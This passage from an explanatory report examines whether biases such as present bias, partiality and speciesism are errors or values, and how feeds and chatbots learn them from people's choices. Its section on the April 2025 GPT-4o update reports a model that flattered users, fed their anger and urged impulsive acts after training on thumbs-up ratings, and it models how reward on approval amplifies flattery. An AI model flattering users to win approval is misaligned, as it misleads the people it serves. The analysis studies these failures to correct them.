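One reply is that people may favour themselves so heavily, or discount so little, that a stranger's present wellbeing never matters more to them than their own later wellbeing. Sung answers that discounting still narrows the gap, and that a very poor person gains far more from the same money. Another reply is that near bias is irrational. On Sung's view, a woman who accepts this must either give up the bias or sometimes sacrifice part of her later wellbeing for others. If she stopped discounting her retirement, she would lose this reason to give, so correcting the bias could reduce what she owes strangers.

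### Are future people too late, or too distant?

Neglecting future generations looks like near bias over a longer timescale. Sidgwick rejected it too, arguing that the date of someone's happiness can't change its value from a universal point of view.

Greene argues that if people care less about benefits that arrive after they die, near bias is the wrong explanation, because it mostly concerns a person's own pleasures and pains and the experience of waiting for them. He asks readers to imagine choosing between one cookie now and two cookies after ten hours in a chamber that suspends consciousness. The two cookies would seem to arrive within seconds, so the single cookie loses much of its appeal. People don't experience any wait for benefits that arrive after their death either, so Greene thinks the likelier reason is social distance, meaning how remote the recipients seem.

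Cowen and Parfit asked how anyone could justify a 21-year-old's death from cancer by saying that Cleopatra had wanted more dessert. Greene doubts that Cleopatra would have cared whether the victim lived in 1522 or 2022, though Cleopatra might have cared whether the victim was a queen.

The evidence doesn't yet settle whether Greene is right. Coleman and DeSteno changed only the date of Mary's broken ankle, and people felt less distress when the injury was further in the future. Greene could answer that a later Mary also seems less close. To test that, researchers would need to vary the date while keeping her apparent closeness the same. There is also some doubt about whether time bias mainly concerns oneself. Sung describes an experiment by Greene and others in which participants read a detailed biography of a stranger. Most then wanted the stranger's bad experiences to be in the past, as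 people usually do for themselves. But that experiment compared the past with the future, while Greene's argument is about the near and distant future.

If Greene is right, neglect of future people is closer to in-group favouritism than to impatience, and its defenders have to argue from relationships. Mogensen explores such a defence, based on declining family relatedness, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*. (His delta is this report's ρ.) A grandchild shares about a quarter of a person's genes and a great-grandchild about an eighth, so if people may favour closer kin, they may favour the grandchild. However, if every descendant has two children, the number of descendants doubles each time relatedness halves, so a generation's combined claim need not shrink even though each descendant's claim does.

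### Partiality towards family, friends and compatriots

Peter Singer's case for impartiality begins with a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in even if it ruins his clothes. Singer argues that people also ought to save distant children at a similar cost, because neither distance nor nationality makes a child's death less bad. He can still approve of parents who concentrate on their own children, but only for an impartial reason, such as that children generally do better that way.

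Bernard Williams thought that such a justification misunderstands love. In his example, a man can save only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If he saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits it in such situations, he has had "one thought too many". Samuel Scheffler argues more generally that valuing a relationship for its own sake includes seeing it as a source of special responsibilities. Someone who saw no more reason to help a friend than a stranger wouldn't really value the friendship.

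Scheffler also takes seriously an objection about fairness. When well-off people form a group and give priority to each other, outsiders miss out on the group's advantages and also lose their claim to equal help. The objection is strongest when the group is a rich country. Compatriots share laws, taxes and public services, which may give them duties to each other, but most have never met. Singer doubts that these ties justify leaving people abroad in extreme poverty.

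Niko Kolodny asks which relationships can justify partiality. Podgorski lists possible grounds, including gratitude to parents, experiences shared with friends, implicit promises, and goods that only someone in the relationship can provide. Simply caring more about a group doesn't justify favouring it, as in Podgorski's example of someone who prefers green-eyed people.

Favouritism in minimal group experiments has none of these grounds, because the participants share only a label. They may expect favours in return, but that would be a self-interested reason, and it doesn't make insiders' interests more important. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that people value such groups as they value their families.

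Partiality becomes prejudice when someone treats outsiders as less worthy because of their group, or denies them what everyone is owed. A mother who reads to her own daughter at bedtime does neither. But if she marks school exams and gives her daughter extra marks, she cheats the other children, even if she does it out of love. Many prejudices also depend on false beliefs, such as the belief that immigrants are lazy or dishonest, whereas a mother can prefer her daughter without thinking her better than other children.

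Even partiality within a real relationship has limits. Sung argues that nobody may leave a stranger in desperate need when helping would require very little sacrifice. She accepts that parents may give their children more weight than themselves, but thinks that giving up present wellbeing to fund a child's pension usually goes too far. This second limit is more open to dispute than the first.

### Singer, Williams and Kagan on species

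Singer holds that equal interests deserve equal consideration, regardless of species. He compares ignoring a pig's pain because it is a pig to ignoring a person's pain because of their race. He doesn't conclude that every life has equal value, because interests can differ. A person who can plan for decades may lose more by dying than a mouse does.

Williams replied in "The Human Prejudice" that there is no cosmic point of view from which to rank species, and that concern for fellow humans belongs to the human outlook from which people make moral judgements. He also denied that this concern works like racism. Racists usually claim that race goes along with some other difference that matters, such as intelligence, whereas "she's a human being" can serve as a reason by itself. To test his critics, he imagined benevolent and wiser aliens who decide to remove humanity for the greater good. He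 thought a human who sided with them would commit a kind of betrayal.

Loyalty may well give people a reason to resist such aliens. But resisting an attack is very different from confining animals for cheaper meat, and loyalty to one's species doesn't show that a pig's suffering is unimportant. Anyone who accepts Williams's argument also has to explain why "human" is a better boundary for loyalty than "my nation", since people have treated nationality as a reason by itself too.

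Shelly Kagan thinks that Singer moves too quickly from the claim that race is morally irrelevant to the claim that species is too. People who find it obvious that humans count more are relying on a moral intuition, and calling the intuition a prejudice doesn't refute it. But Kagan suspects that most people aren't speciesists. They would probably give an intelligent alien much the same weight as a human, which suggests that they care about persons, meaning rational beings aware of themselves as existing over time. Newborn babies and some people with severe cognitive disabilities don't fit that description. Kagan suggests that they may count for more because they could have been persons. Critics find it odd that an ability someone never had should raise her moral weight.

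On Kagan's view, animals can have a lower w than humans, but not a w of zero. Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, point out that philosophers have long accepted sentience, the capacity for good or bad experiences, as sufficient for moral consideration. They cite estimates that humans kill more than 80 billion land vertebrates a year for food and other uses. If each counted for a hundredth as much as a person, the harm would equal that of inflicting the same suffering on 800 million people. Someone can therefore reject Singer's equality and still object strongly to how people treat animals. Horta and Rozas add that people who give animals less weight must also consider how animals will fare in the long term.

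### Does evolution discredit these values?

Some philosophers question a value by asking where it came from. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) uses this example, inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce, to explain evolutionary debunking arguments. Proponents of these arguments claim that natural selection shaped a value but doesn't track moral truth. They conclude that people aren't justified in holding the value, which is weaker than concluding that it is wrong.

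In-group favouritism is an obvious target for evolutionary arguments against moral beliefs, because ancestors who helped their own group may have left more descendants whether or not outsiders mattered less. François Jaquet extends the argument to speciesism, which he traces to the same tribal tendencies. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that evolution undermines egoistic values but not universal benevolence. Equal concern for strangers would probably have been a reproductive handicap, so selection doesn't easily explain why anyone believes in it, and they attribute the belief to reason instead.

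Evolutionary explanations can cast doubt on impartial values too. Benevolence requires some idea of what is good for people, and most benevolent people start from the belief that suffering is bad. Natural selection can explain that belief at least as easily as it explains love of one's family, since animals that didn't mind injury would have died young. If an evolutionary origin discredits the belief, an impartial person may still want to benefit everyone equally but will have less idea how.

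Broader debunking arguments cast doubt on even more values. Sharon Street argues that, if moral truths exist independently of what people think, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for evolved values to match them. Her argument applies to moral values in general, so anyone who uses it against favouritism must explain why it doesn't also undermine impartiality. Street herself holds that moral truths depend on people's attitudes and on what those attitudes would support after scrutiny. Most people would probably still put their own children first after any amount of scrutiny, so her view may support partiality too.

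Evolutionary debunking arguments can reasonably make people less confident in an intuition that favours their own side, but they can't show that impartiality is correct without a separate reason to trust it. That reason might be that impartial principles survive criticism from people in many different positions. In that case, the support for impartiality comes mainly from surviving the criticism, and the evolutionary argument adds little.

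Dale and Saad apply these arguments to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on an appropriate set of values. A system that copies human preferences may copy values that evolution gives us reason to doubt. But a system trained to act on debunking arguments might discard values that people are right to hold. For example, it might correctly reject speciesism as a product of tribalism, then apply the same reasoning to friendship and family. A system might also first encounter such an argument after its release and change its values in response, even if the argument is unsound.

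Dale and Saad would rather a powerful AI system changed its values too little than too much, as long as humans can correct it later, because a system that wrongly abandons a value could do irreversible damage. They suggest a "parliament" of AI models with different moral outlooks, which would act only when a large share of its members agreed. They describe how researchers could test this but report no results. Their caution has a drawback, which they partly acknowledge. Doing nothing is safer only when delay does little harm, and farm animals are already suffering.

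### Four tests

Four questions help to sort mistakes from values. Does the person disown the bias on reflection? Does it rest on a false belief? Does it wrong others? Can it be reasonably defended? The answers below treat partiality within relationships separately from favouritism based on a label, because the answers for the two are so different.

| Bias | Disowned on reflection? | False belief? | Wrongs others? | Reasonable defence? |
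|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Often | Sometimes | Seldom | Weak |
| Visibility bias | Often, when the harms are equal | Often | When it misdirects help | Limited |
| Partiality to family and friends | Rarely | Not usually | Only beyond certain limits | Strong |
| Favouring people who share a label | Varies | Often | Yes, when the stakes are real | Weak |
| Speciesism | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes, if animals' interests count | Disputed |
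| Neglect of future generations | Unclear | Sometimes | Yes, when it causes serious harm | Weak for zero weight |

Present bias does badly on the first test. The woman who keeps resolving to save and keeps spending the money disowns her bias whenever she plans ahead. If she also expects to do better next month, she has a false belief about herself. A defender of present bias could say that her decision to spend is as much hers as her plan to save, so the plan has no special authority. This is a fair point about spending on a single holiday, but it is less convincing when she regrets the same choice year after year.

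Visibility bias often involves a factual mistake. People in Han and colleagues' model, for example, overestimate how well things are going, and a donor may wrongly believe that a named child needs more help than unnamed children. Helping identified people first can sometimes be defended. A trapped miner faces almost certain death, while a safety measure may reduce a tiny risk for each of a million drivers, and some philosophers think the miner has a stronger individual claim than any one driver. That defence depends on how much risk each person faces, so it doesn't support preferring a photographed victim over someone in equal danger who hasn't been photographed.

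Parents rarely disown their love for their children, and they can justify it without any false belief. They wrong others only when they take what others are owed, as the mother does when she inflates her daughter's marks. Someone who favours people merely for sharing a label has no comparable defence. This may be harmless in a game for small stakes, but an employer who does it denies other applicants a fair chance.

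Neglecting future generations wrongs them if people today knowingly leave them serious, avoidable harm. CUSP's *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, an essay from a British research centre on sustainable prosperity, argues that short-term policies are already doing this through climate change and biodiversity loss. Uncertainty and growing wealth can justify spending less on a distant problem, and special ties may justify somewhat more concern for one's own children, but none of these justifies giving a person no weight because she will be born in 2150. Some people may also neglect her because they falsely believe that nothing done now can affect her.

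The tests conflict most sharply over speciesism. Many people would still rank humans above animals after careful thought, so on the first test it looks like a value. Some of them underestimate what animals feel, and better evidence could change how much weight they give animals. Others know the evidence and give animals less weight anyway. Singer and Williams disagree about whether this wrongs animals, so the third test doesn't settle which of them is right. But the most serious defences of speciesism, including Kagan's, are about how much less an animal's suffering counts, so a person who accepts one still needs a reason to cause that suffering.

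## How does a system trained on people's choices learn their present bias?

Present bias enters training data whenever people choose on the spot between an immediate benefit and a later one. Software that treats every choice as evidence of what is best for the person will then undervalue later benefits. If it offers only the option with the highest estimated value, it will consistently offer the immediate benefit, even if people chose it only slightly more often than the later one.

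### A clip and a lesson

Suppose a video site can offer a user two videos. A funny clip gives her 6 units of wellbeing now and nothing later. A Portuguese lesson gives her 1 unit now and 6 later, when she visits Lisbon. If δ is 1, there is no ordinary discounting, so the lesson is better for her by 7 units to 6.

Her β is 0.75, which is also the 2025 average for rewards other than money. When she opens the site, the lesson counts for 1 + 0.75 × 6 = 5.5 units and the clip for 6, so she picks the clip. A day earlier, with both videos still in the future, she would have compared 7 with 6 and picked the lesson. Anyone with a β below 5/6, or about 0.83, would pick the clip on the spot, because 1 + 6β would be less than 6.

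Preference learning usually assumes that people choose what they value more, apart from random error. A common version of the assumption is:

odds of choosing the clip = exp(s × (value of clip − value of lesson))

Here s measures how closely choices follow values, and at s = 0 people choose at random. The user acts as if the clip were half a unit better than the lesson, so with an s of 0.81 she picks it 60 per cent of the time. Software that works backwards from the 60 per cent will also estimate that the clip is half a unit better. It will correctly predict how often she picks the clip but be wrong about what is good for her, since the lesson is better by a whole unit.

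Recent methods for training language models on human approval have the same weakness, because they also assume consistent preferences, often through a formula of this type (Shirali, 2025, *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*).

### Two users who make the same choice

A second user has no present bias (β = 1), but she has less use for Portuguese, so the lesson's later benefit to her is only 4.5. The lesson is worth 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 to her and the clip is worth 6. She therefore chooses the clip exactly as often as the first user does, but for her it is the right choice. A site that steered both women towards the lesson would help the first and harm the second.

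The system can't distinguish the two users from choices they make on the spot, because those choices depend only on β multiplied by the later benefit. That product is 4.5 for both users, and it would also be 4.5 for someone with a β of 0.5 and a later benefit of 9. A million more clicks would only make the estimate of 4.5 more precise. Adding other videos doesn't help either, because an unbiased user whose later benefits were all a quarter smaller would make the same choices as the first user on every video.

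A choice made in advance does separate the two users. Asked a day ahead, the first picks the lesson, while the second still picks the clip, valuing it at 6 and the lesson at 5.5. Sites record some advance choices, such as when people save a film to watch later. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) cites a study of the DVD rental service Quickflix that found customers watched films in a different order from the one in which they had queued them.

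Economists have asked whether the timing of a single task could reveal present bias instead. A student who has a month to write an essay and finishes it on the last night may be present-biased, or she may have been waiting for a free evening that never came. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, studied people whose costs and benefits of doing a task vary randomly from day to day. They proved that if those who haven't finished become steadily more likely to do so as the deadline approaches, any β and δ can explain the data under some assumed pattern of daily costs and benefits.

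The problem extends beyond deadlines. Inverse reinforcement learning is the technique of working out someone's goals from her behaviour. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that when a person doesn't discount the future at a constant rate, the technique generally can't recover enough about her goals to identify the best course of action for her. So the uncertainty can affect which video the site ought to recommend, as it does with the two users here.

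### Estimating the bias along with the preference

Software can make progress in learning present bias if its designers build in a theory of it. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which concerns AI systems with a duty to act in someone's interests, explains that analysts must either assume a discount rate or fit one to the data. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) fitted one in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their program considers a range of hypothetical people who differ in what they like, how steeply they discount the future, how erratic they are and whether they foresee their own temptations. It calculates how likely each of them would have been to act as the observed person did, and gives more weight to the likelier ones.

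Researchers tested one such program on a simple map with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route towards the café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Unless Alice is very erratic, the program infers that she values the café more, because she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts at close range. Alice's route, like a choice made a day ahead, is evidence of what she prefers when the temptation is not immediate.

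In another test, the observed person ate doughnuts on two trips out of three. The program still put the probability that she preferred the café at 0.59, only slightly above even. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as random error.

Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of routes like Alice's and Beth's. After seeing two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, the participants gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation and to avoiding it. The experiment therefore shows that people readily explain behaviour by temptation, but it doesn't show how often those explanations are right.

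### Why an assumption is unavoidable

Choices made in advance separate the two video users only if β is the right way to describe them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make no such assumption. They describe behaviour as the product of a person's hidden wants and a hidden "planner", which includes all her biases and turns those wants into actions. They show that even an observer who knew what she would do in every situation could pair any set of wants with some planner that produces exactly that behaviour.

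The first user's behaviour therefore has many explanations, even if the site knows both her choices. She may value the lesson more and have a β of 0.75, or she may value the clip more and overrate self-improvement when she plans ahead. She may want nothing, and just pick clips on the spot and lessons in advance. She may even want the opposite of everything she chooses, and choose wrongly every time.

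The last two explanations are absurd, and scientists would normally hope to rule them out by preferring simpler theories. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. On this measure, "she wants nothing" is among the simplest explanations, because the program only has to copy her behaviour. The incompetent version is about as simple as the sensible one, since it reverses both her wants and her planner. A sensible explanation also has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, which makes it long. They argue for this last point but do not prove it, and their formal results assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

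Choosing the wrong explanation could lead to very large losses. Whatever a system does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some set of wants that fits people's behaviour. To rule out such wants, designers have to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake.

One such assumption is that the choice a person makes a day ahead shows what is good for her. This is reasonable, because people often reject their present bias when they plan. But designers have to supply the assumption themselves, since someone who trusts the choice made on the spot can accept the same data and disagree. People make assumptions like this about each other every day and often agree, so the result is no reason to give up on learning preferences. It does mean that a company can't justify its recommendations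 by the data alone.

### From a lean to a rule

Mistaking the bias for a preference does more damage once the site acts on the mistake. The first user picks the clip 60 per cent of the time, so if the site left her to choose, she would get an average of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 7 = 6.4 units a visit. But suppose the site has one slot at the top of the page and always fills it with the video she is more likely to choose. She then sees the clip on every visit and gets 6 units. Showing each video as often as she picks it would reflect her bias, but always showing the clip amplifies it. The site also stops collecting evidence about lessons, which makes the error harder to discover.

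Chatbot developers usually restrain this effect with a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. Suppose the original model gives flattering and candid answers equally often, and people prefer the flattering one 60 per cent of the time. On the usual scale for scoring answers, the best-scoring model then has these odds:

odds of a flattering answer = 1.5^(1/c)

Here 1.5 is the odds in people's own judgements (60 to 40), and c is the strength of the penalty. At c = 1 the model flatters 60 per cent of the time, matching people's lean exactly. Any weaker penalty amplifies the lean. At c = 0.1, for example, the odds are about 58 to 1, and the model flatters 98 per cent of the time.

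### When longer sessions make people worse off

Many sites try to increase the time people spend on them, often called engagement. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) analyses a site whose owners want to make users happy but can observe only their behaviour. It compares them to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips. The guest who emptied it may love chips, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

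In their mathematical model, each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. Each item has a probability p of appealing to the impulsive side, in which case she moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". Otherwise the thoughtful side decides. After each item there is a probability q that the thoughtful side still has something to gain from the session. While it does, an item is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. This gives two formulas:

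benefit per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p × W/(1 − p)

items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items she wants to watch, and the second covers those she watches afterwards because she can't stop. Before each visit, her thoughtful side estimates the benefit, and she stays away if the estimate is negative.

The table shows what happens as the site makes its content more moreish, with v at 3, W at 1 and q at 0.8.

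| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Benefit per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

If a site tracked only session length, that measure would rise at each step until the user abruptly left. With these numbers, sessions are longest when p is about 0.91, where her benefit is zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the longest sessions always leave the user with zero benefit when moreishness is the only thing the site can change.

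Better content also lengthens sessions. If p is 0 and q rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the user watches 10 items and gains 20 units. She would also watch 10 items if q stayed at 0.8 and p rose to 5/6, but would gain only 5 units. The site can't tell these cases apart by session length, just as it can't tell the two video users apart by their clicks.

But maximising engagement isn't always harmful. If more moreish videos are also more enjoyable, making content more moreish can benefit users up to a point. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement is a good guide to users' wellbeing when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. When maximising engagement isn't best for users, the content that maximises it is either more moreish than the best content for them, or holds their interest for longer while giving them less per item. A ten-part tutorial on a job that takes two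 minutes to explain would do the latter.

The model is theoretical, and Kleinberg and colleagues don't estimate p for any real site. The model also treats the thoughtful side's preferences as the user's real ones, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Its most useful result is that a site can harm its users by misreading their behaviour, even if it doesn't put profit ahead of them. Surveys could help a site detect this, for example by asking users how long they had wanted to stay.

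### What to recommend to someone who is easily tempted

Kleinberg's model concerns how long people stay. Anwar and colleagues study which item they choose, and give each item two qualities. Enrichment is the benefit a user really gets from it, and temptation is its immediate pull. She picks the option with the highest score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ (lambda) is the weight she gives to enrichment. The clip and lesson fit this formula exactly if enrichment is the total benefit, temptation is the benefit now and λ equals β. The lesson scores 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 1 = 5.5, as before.

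Now suppose users can always do something else instead. The site recommends one video, and the first user's alternative is online gambling, which gives her 14 units now but takes away 11 later. Gambling is worth only 3 units to her in total, but she values it at 14 − 0.75 × 11 = 5.75. If the site recommends the lesson, which she values at 5.5, she leaves to gamble. If it recommends the clip, which she values at 6, she stays and gets 6 units instead of 3.

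Now suppose that her alternative is revising for an exam, which is worth −4 units now and 13 later. She values revision at 5.75 too, although it is worth 9 in total. She would watch the clip instead of revising, but the lesson is dull enough that she would turn it down and revise. The site therefore does best by recommending the lesson.

Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment, including the enrichment the user gets from her alternative if she rejects the recommendation. The proof assumes the site knows everything about the user except which alternative she has at that moment. To estimate enrichment and temptation from real data, they assume people's ratings depend more on enrichment than their choices do, because rating something involves more reflection than choosing it.

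In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, the strategy beat recommendations based on clicks, on ratings, on temptation alone and on enrichment alone. It also did best in a test with real film ratings from the website MovieLens, though that test used simulated clicks and assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. Both tests show that the strategy works if people behave as the model assumes, which is much weaker evidence than a trial with real viewers. The model is also better suited to sites where people choose what to watch than to feeds where they consume each item as soon as it appears.

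### What it costs a user to steer a feed

Users might be able to solve the problem themselves by ignoring clips until the site learned to offer lessons. Shirali calculated how patient they would need to be. In his model, a user's thoughtful side decides whether to open an item and the impulsive side decides how long to stay. The site maximises viewing time and updates its estimate of the user's preferences after each item. If enough other users really do prefer clips, the site shows everyone clips until an individual's behaviour changes that estimate enough.

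Refusing a clip tells the site something about the user, but she loses the clip's benefit. Refusing is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead:

steps she must look ahead > lesson's benefit ÷ (lesson's benefit − clip's benefit)

In the running example this is 7 ÷ (7 − 6), so she must look more than seven steps ahead. She must look that far because she gives up 6 units now and gains only 1 each time the site later shows her a lesson instead of a clip. If she looks less far ahead, she watches every clip, so the site has in effect trained her.

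Shirali's formula uses ordinary discounting. Present bias makes steering even harder, because the user gives up 6 units now and gets all the gains later. At a β of 0.75, each gain counts for only 0.75 of its value, so she needs more than eight later lessons, rather than more than six, to make up for the lost clip. The users with the most reason to retrain their feeds are therefore among the least likely to do it.

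A button for showing disinterest would help, even if pressing it were a slight nuisance, because she would no longer have to refuse every clip to make her point. If the nuisance amounts to half a unit and she watches clips for twice as long as lessons, she must look ahead 4.5 steps instead of 7.

These figures depend on the generous assumptions that users know exactly how much each kind of video benefits them and that the site correctly interprets what they do. Real users would often have to experiment, so steering would probably be harder for them.

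### Flattery and the April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Human judgement affects a chatbot through the selection of training data, learning from preferences, auditing and supervision at work, according to *AI alignment is a human problem* by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues. They count biased judgement among five main obstacles to making that supervision reliable. Present bias could enter at any of these points. A person who rates an answer straight away knows how it feels to read but not yet whether the advice was good, and a paid rater may never find out.

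One likely result of training on people's choices is sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the term for a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, especially through flattery or agreement. A flattering answer is more pleasant now than a candid one, but less useful later.

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a noticeably sycophantic version of GPT-4o. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and GPT-4o was one of its main models. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

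OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

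The tests before the release had not stopped it. A small group of users tried the new model and the results looked good, but OpenAI judged that trial by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, mostly the same sort of immediate signal that had helped cause the problem. If people approve of flattery when they read it, a trial that measures their approval will make a flattering model look like an improvement. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh their impressions against the favourable trial results, and it decided to release the model. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would block future releases over such concerns even when user trials look good.

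The episode fits the clip and lesson example, but it doesn't prove that present bias was the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and described its explanation as an early assessment. Some users may also have approved of the answers because they like flattery even on reflection, and others because they believed the praise was accurate. The right remedy depends on the explanation, because waiting before asking for a rating would help with present bias but not with a lasting taste for praise. To tell the explanations apart, OpenAI could ask the same users to rate the same answers again a few weeks later, once they had acted on the advice. OpenAI doesn't report such a comparison in either of its two accounts.

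## Do today's feeds and language models share these biases?

Feeds and language models show several of these biases, though not always as strongly as people do or in the same direction. In audits of Facebook and Twitter from the early 2020s, researchers found more favouritism or hostility between groups than users said they wanted. Language models rank people by nationality when researchers make them choose, and they treat pigs differently from dogs. In some tests, newer models show more concern for animals. There is very little evidence about future generations or identified victims.

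### Facebook's feed and its friend suggestions

People scroll through friends' posts quickly but usually think for longer before adding a friend. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to test whether software learns more favouritism from snap decisions than from considered ones. It compares Facebook's News Feed, which ranks friends' posts, with People You May Know, which ranks possible new friends. The 300 people surveyed reported more deliberation over friend suggestions than over posts on all nine measures.

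For the American audit, participants shared their screens over Zoom while research assistants recorded the first 60 posts and the apparent race of each poster. Participants rated how much they wanted to see posts from each of these people, from 1 to 7. Many also went through 60 friend suggestions. Participants didn't know the study was about race, and none of the 50 asked to guess its purpose mentioned race. A second audit, in India, compared Hindus and Muslims.

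The table shows how much higher Facebook placed people from the user's own group, after the researchers adjusted for users' ratings. The figures in brackets are the upper ends of the 95 per cent intervals.

| Audit | Participants | Posts in News Feed | Friend suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, by race | 662 for posts, 436 for suggestions | 1.19 places higher | No detectable difference (up to 0.19) |
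| India, by religion | 200 | 1.11 places higher | No detectable difference (up to 0.84) |

A gap of about one place matters little for a single post. But in the American audit, own-group posts in the quarter that users least wanted to see ranked about as high as outsiders' posts in the second-lowest quarter. These outsiders were people the users had already chosen as friends.

Users' ratings showed hardly any preference for their own group. Among 104 users whose recent activity the researchers also recorded, own-group posts made up 44.7 per cent of the ten posts they most wanted to see, 50.5 per cent of the first ten Facebook showed them, and 59.9 per cent of the ten they had most recently reacted to or commented on. The feed therefore showed more favouritism than users' stated preferences but less than their behaviour. Agan and colleagues call the result a "double penalty" because outsiders'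 posts appear lower in the feed and users then respond to fewer of those they see.

Relatives don't explain the gap, because it remained when the researchers looked only at posts from people outside the user's family. Participants might have hidden their prejudices when rating posts, but they would have had to keep a running tally across dozens of ratings without knowing the study's purpose. The comparison between the two features is less secure, because they differ in more than how quickly people use them, and because participants rated friend suggestions by how well they knew the person rather than how much they wanted the suggestion.

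To isolate the effect of haste, Agan and colleagues asked 981 people in a laboratory experiment to choose four films from recommendations by strangers, whose randomly assigned names signalled race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a countdown clock that ran in milliseconds. Others had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty of time. Participants were more likely to choose a film recommended by someone from their own group, by 1.4 percentage points when unhurried and 3.1 points when rushed, from a base of about 17 or 18 per cent. The researchers then trained one ranking program on the unhurried choices and another on the rushed ones. The first ranked own-group recommendations about one place higher than others, and the second ranked them 2.7 places higher.

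In a repeat with 753 white men, participants showed no statistically clear favouritism, whether or not they were rushed. But the programs placed own-group recommendations 1.9 places higher when trained on unhurried choices and 3.3 places higher when trained on rushed ones. Pooling thousands of choices averages out the many personal reasons for picking a film, which may leave a slight lean towards insiders that ranking then exaggerates. If people click on 10.2 per cent of insiders' posts and 10 per cent of outsiders' posts, a program that has no other information about the posts will put every insider's post above every outsider's.

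### What Twitter's ranking favoured

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter in February 2023, before it became X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the site's engagement ranking would have shown each of 806 American users. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Comparing the two sets shows what the ranking adds to people's own decisions about whom to follow.

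The ranking selected tweets that were more partisan and more hostile towards a political out-group, both by 0.24 standard deviations. It also favoured tweets expressing sadness, anxiety and especially anger, which rose by 0.47 standard deviations overall and by 0.75 among political tweets. After reading the selected tweets, readers felt worse about the other political side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08).

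Users valued the tweets the ranking selected slightly more than the most recent ones overall, but they valued the political tweets it selected less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. So for political content, the ranking showed people more hostility than they would have found in either the accounts they chose to follow or the tweets they said they wanted. The amplification of angry tweets also resembles visibility bias, since they are more vivid than calm ones. But the audit didn't compare identified victims with statistical ones, so it is only indirect evidence of that bias.

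Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by selecting, from the roughly 20 tweets each user had judged, the ten that the user most wanted to see. These tweets expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship than those in Twitter's feed. They were also less hostile, but almost entirely because fewer of them attacked the reader's own side. A Democrat, for example, would have seen fewer attacks on Democrats and about as many on Republicans. The simulated feed also contained fewer tweets from the other side. Using stated preferences therefore reduced the amplification of anger but still reflected users' political favouritism.

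These results differ from the Facebook audit, in which favouritism by race and religion barely appeared in what people said they wanted. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be partly deliberate. If so, asking users to reflect could reduce racial favouritism in a feed but do little about political hostility. Their test gives limited support for that conclusion, because the engagement ranking had chosen about half of the 20 tweets. Users might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if the sample had contained more of them.

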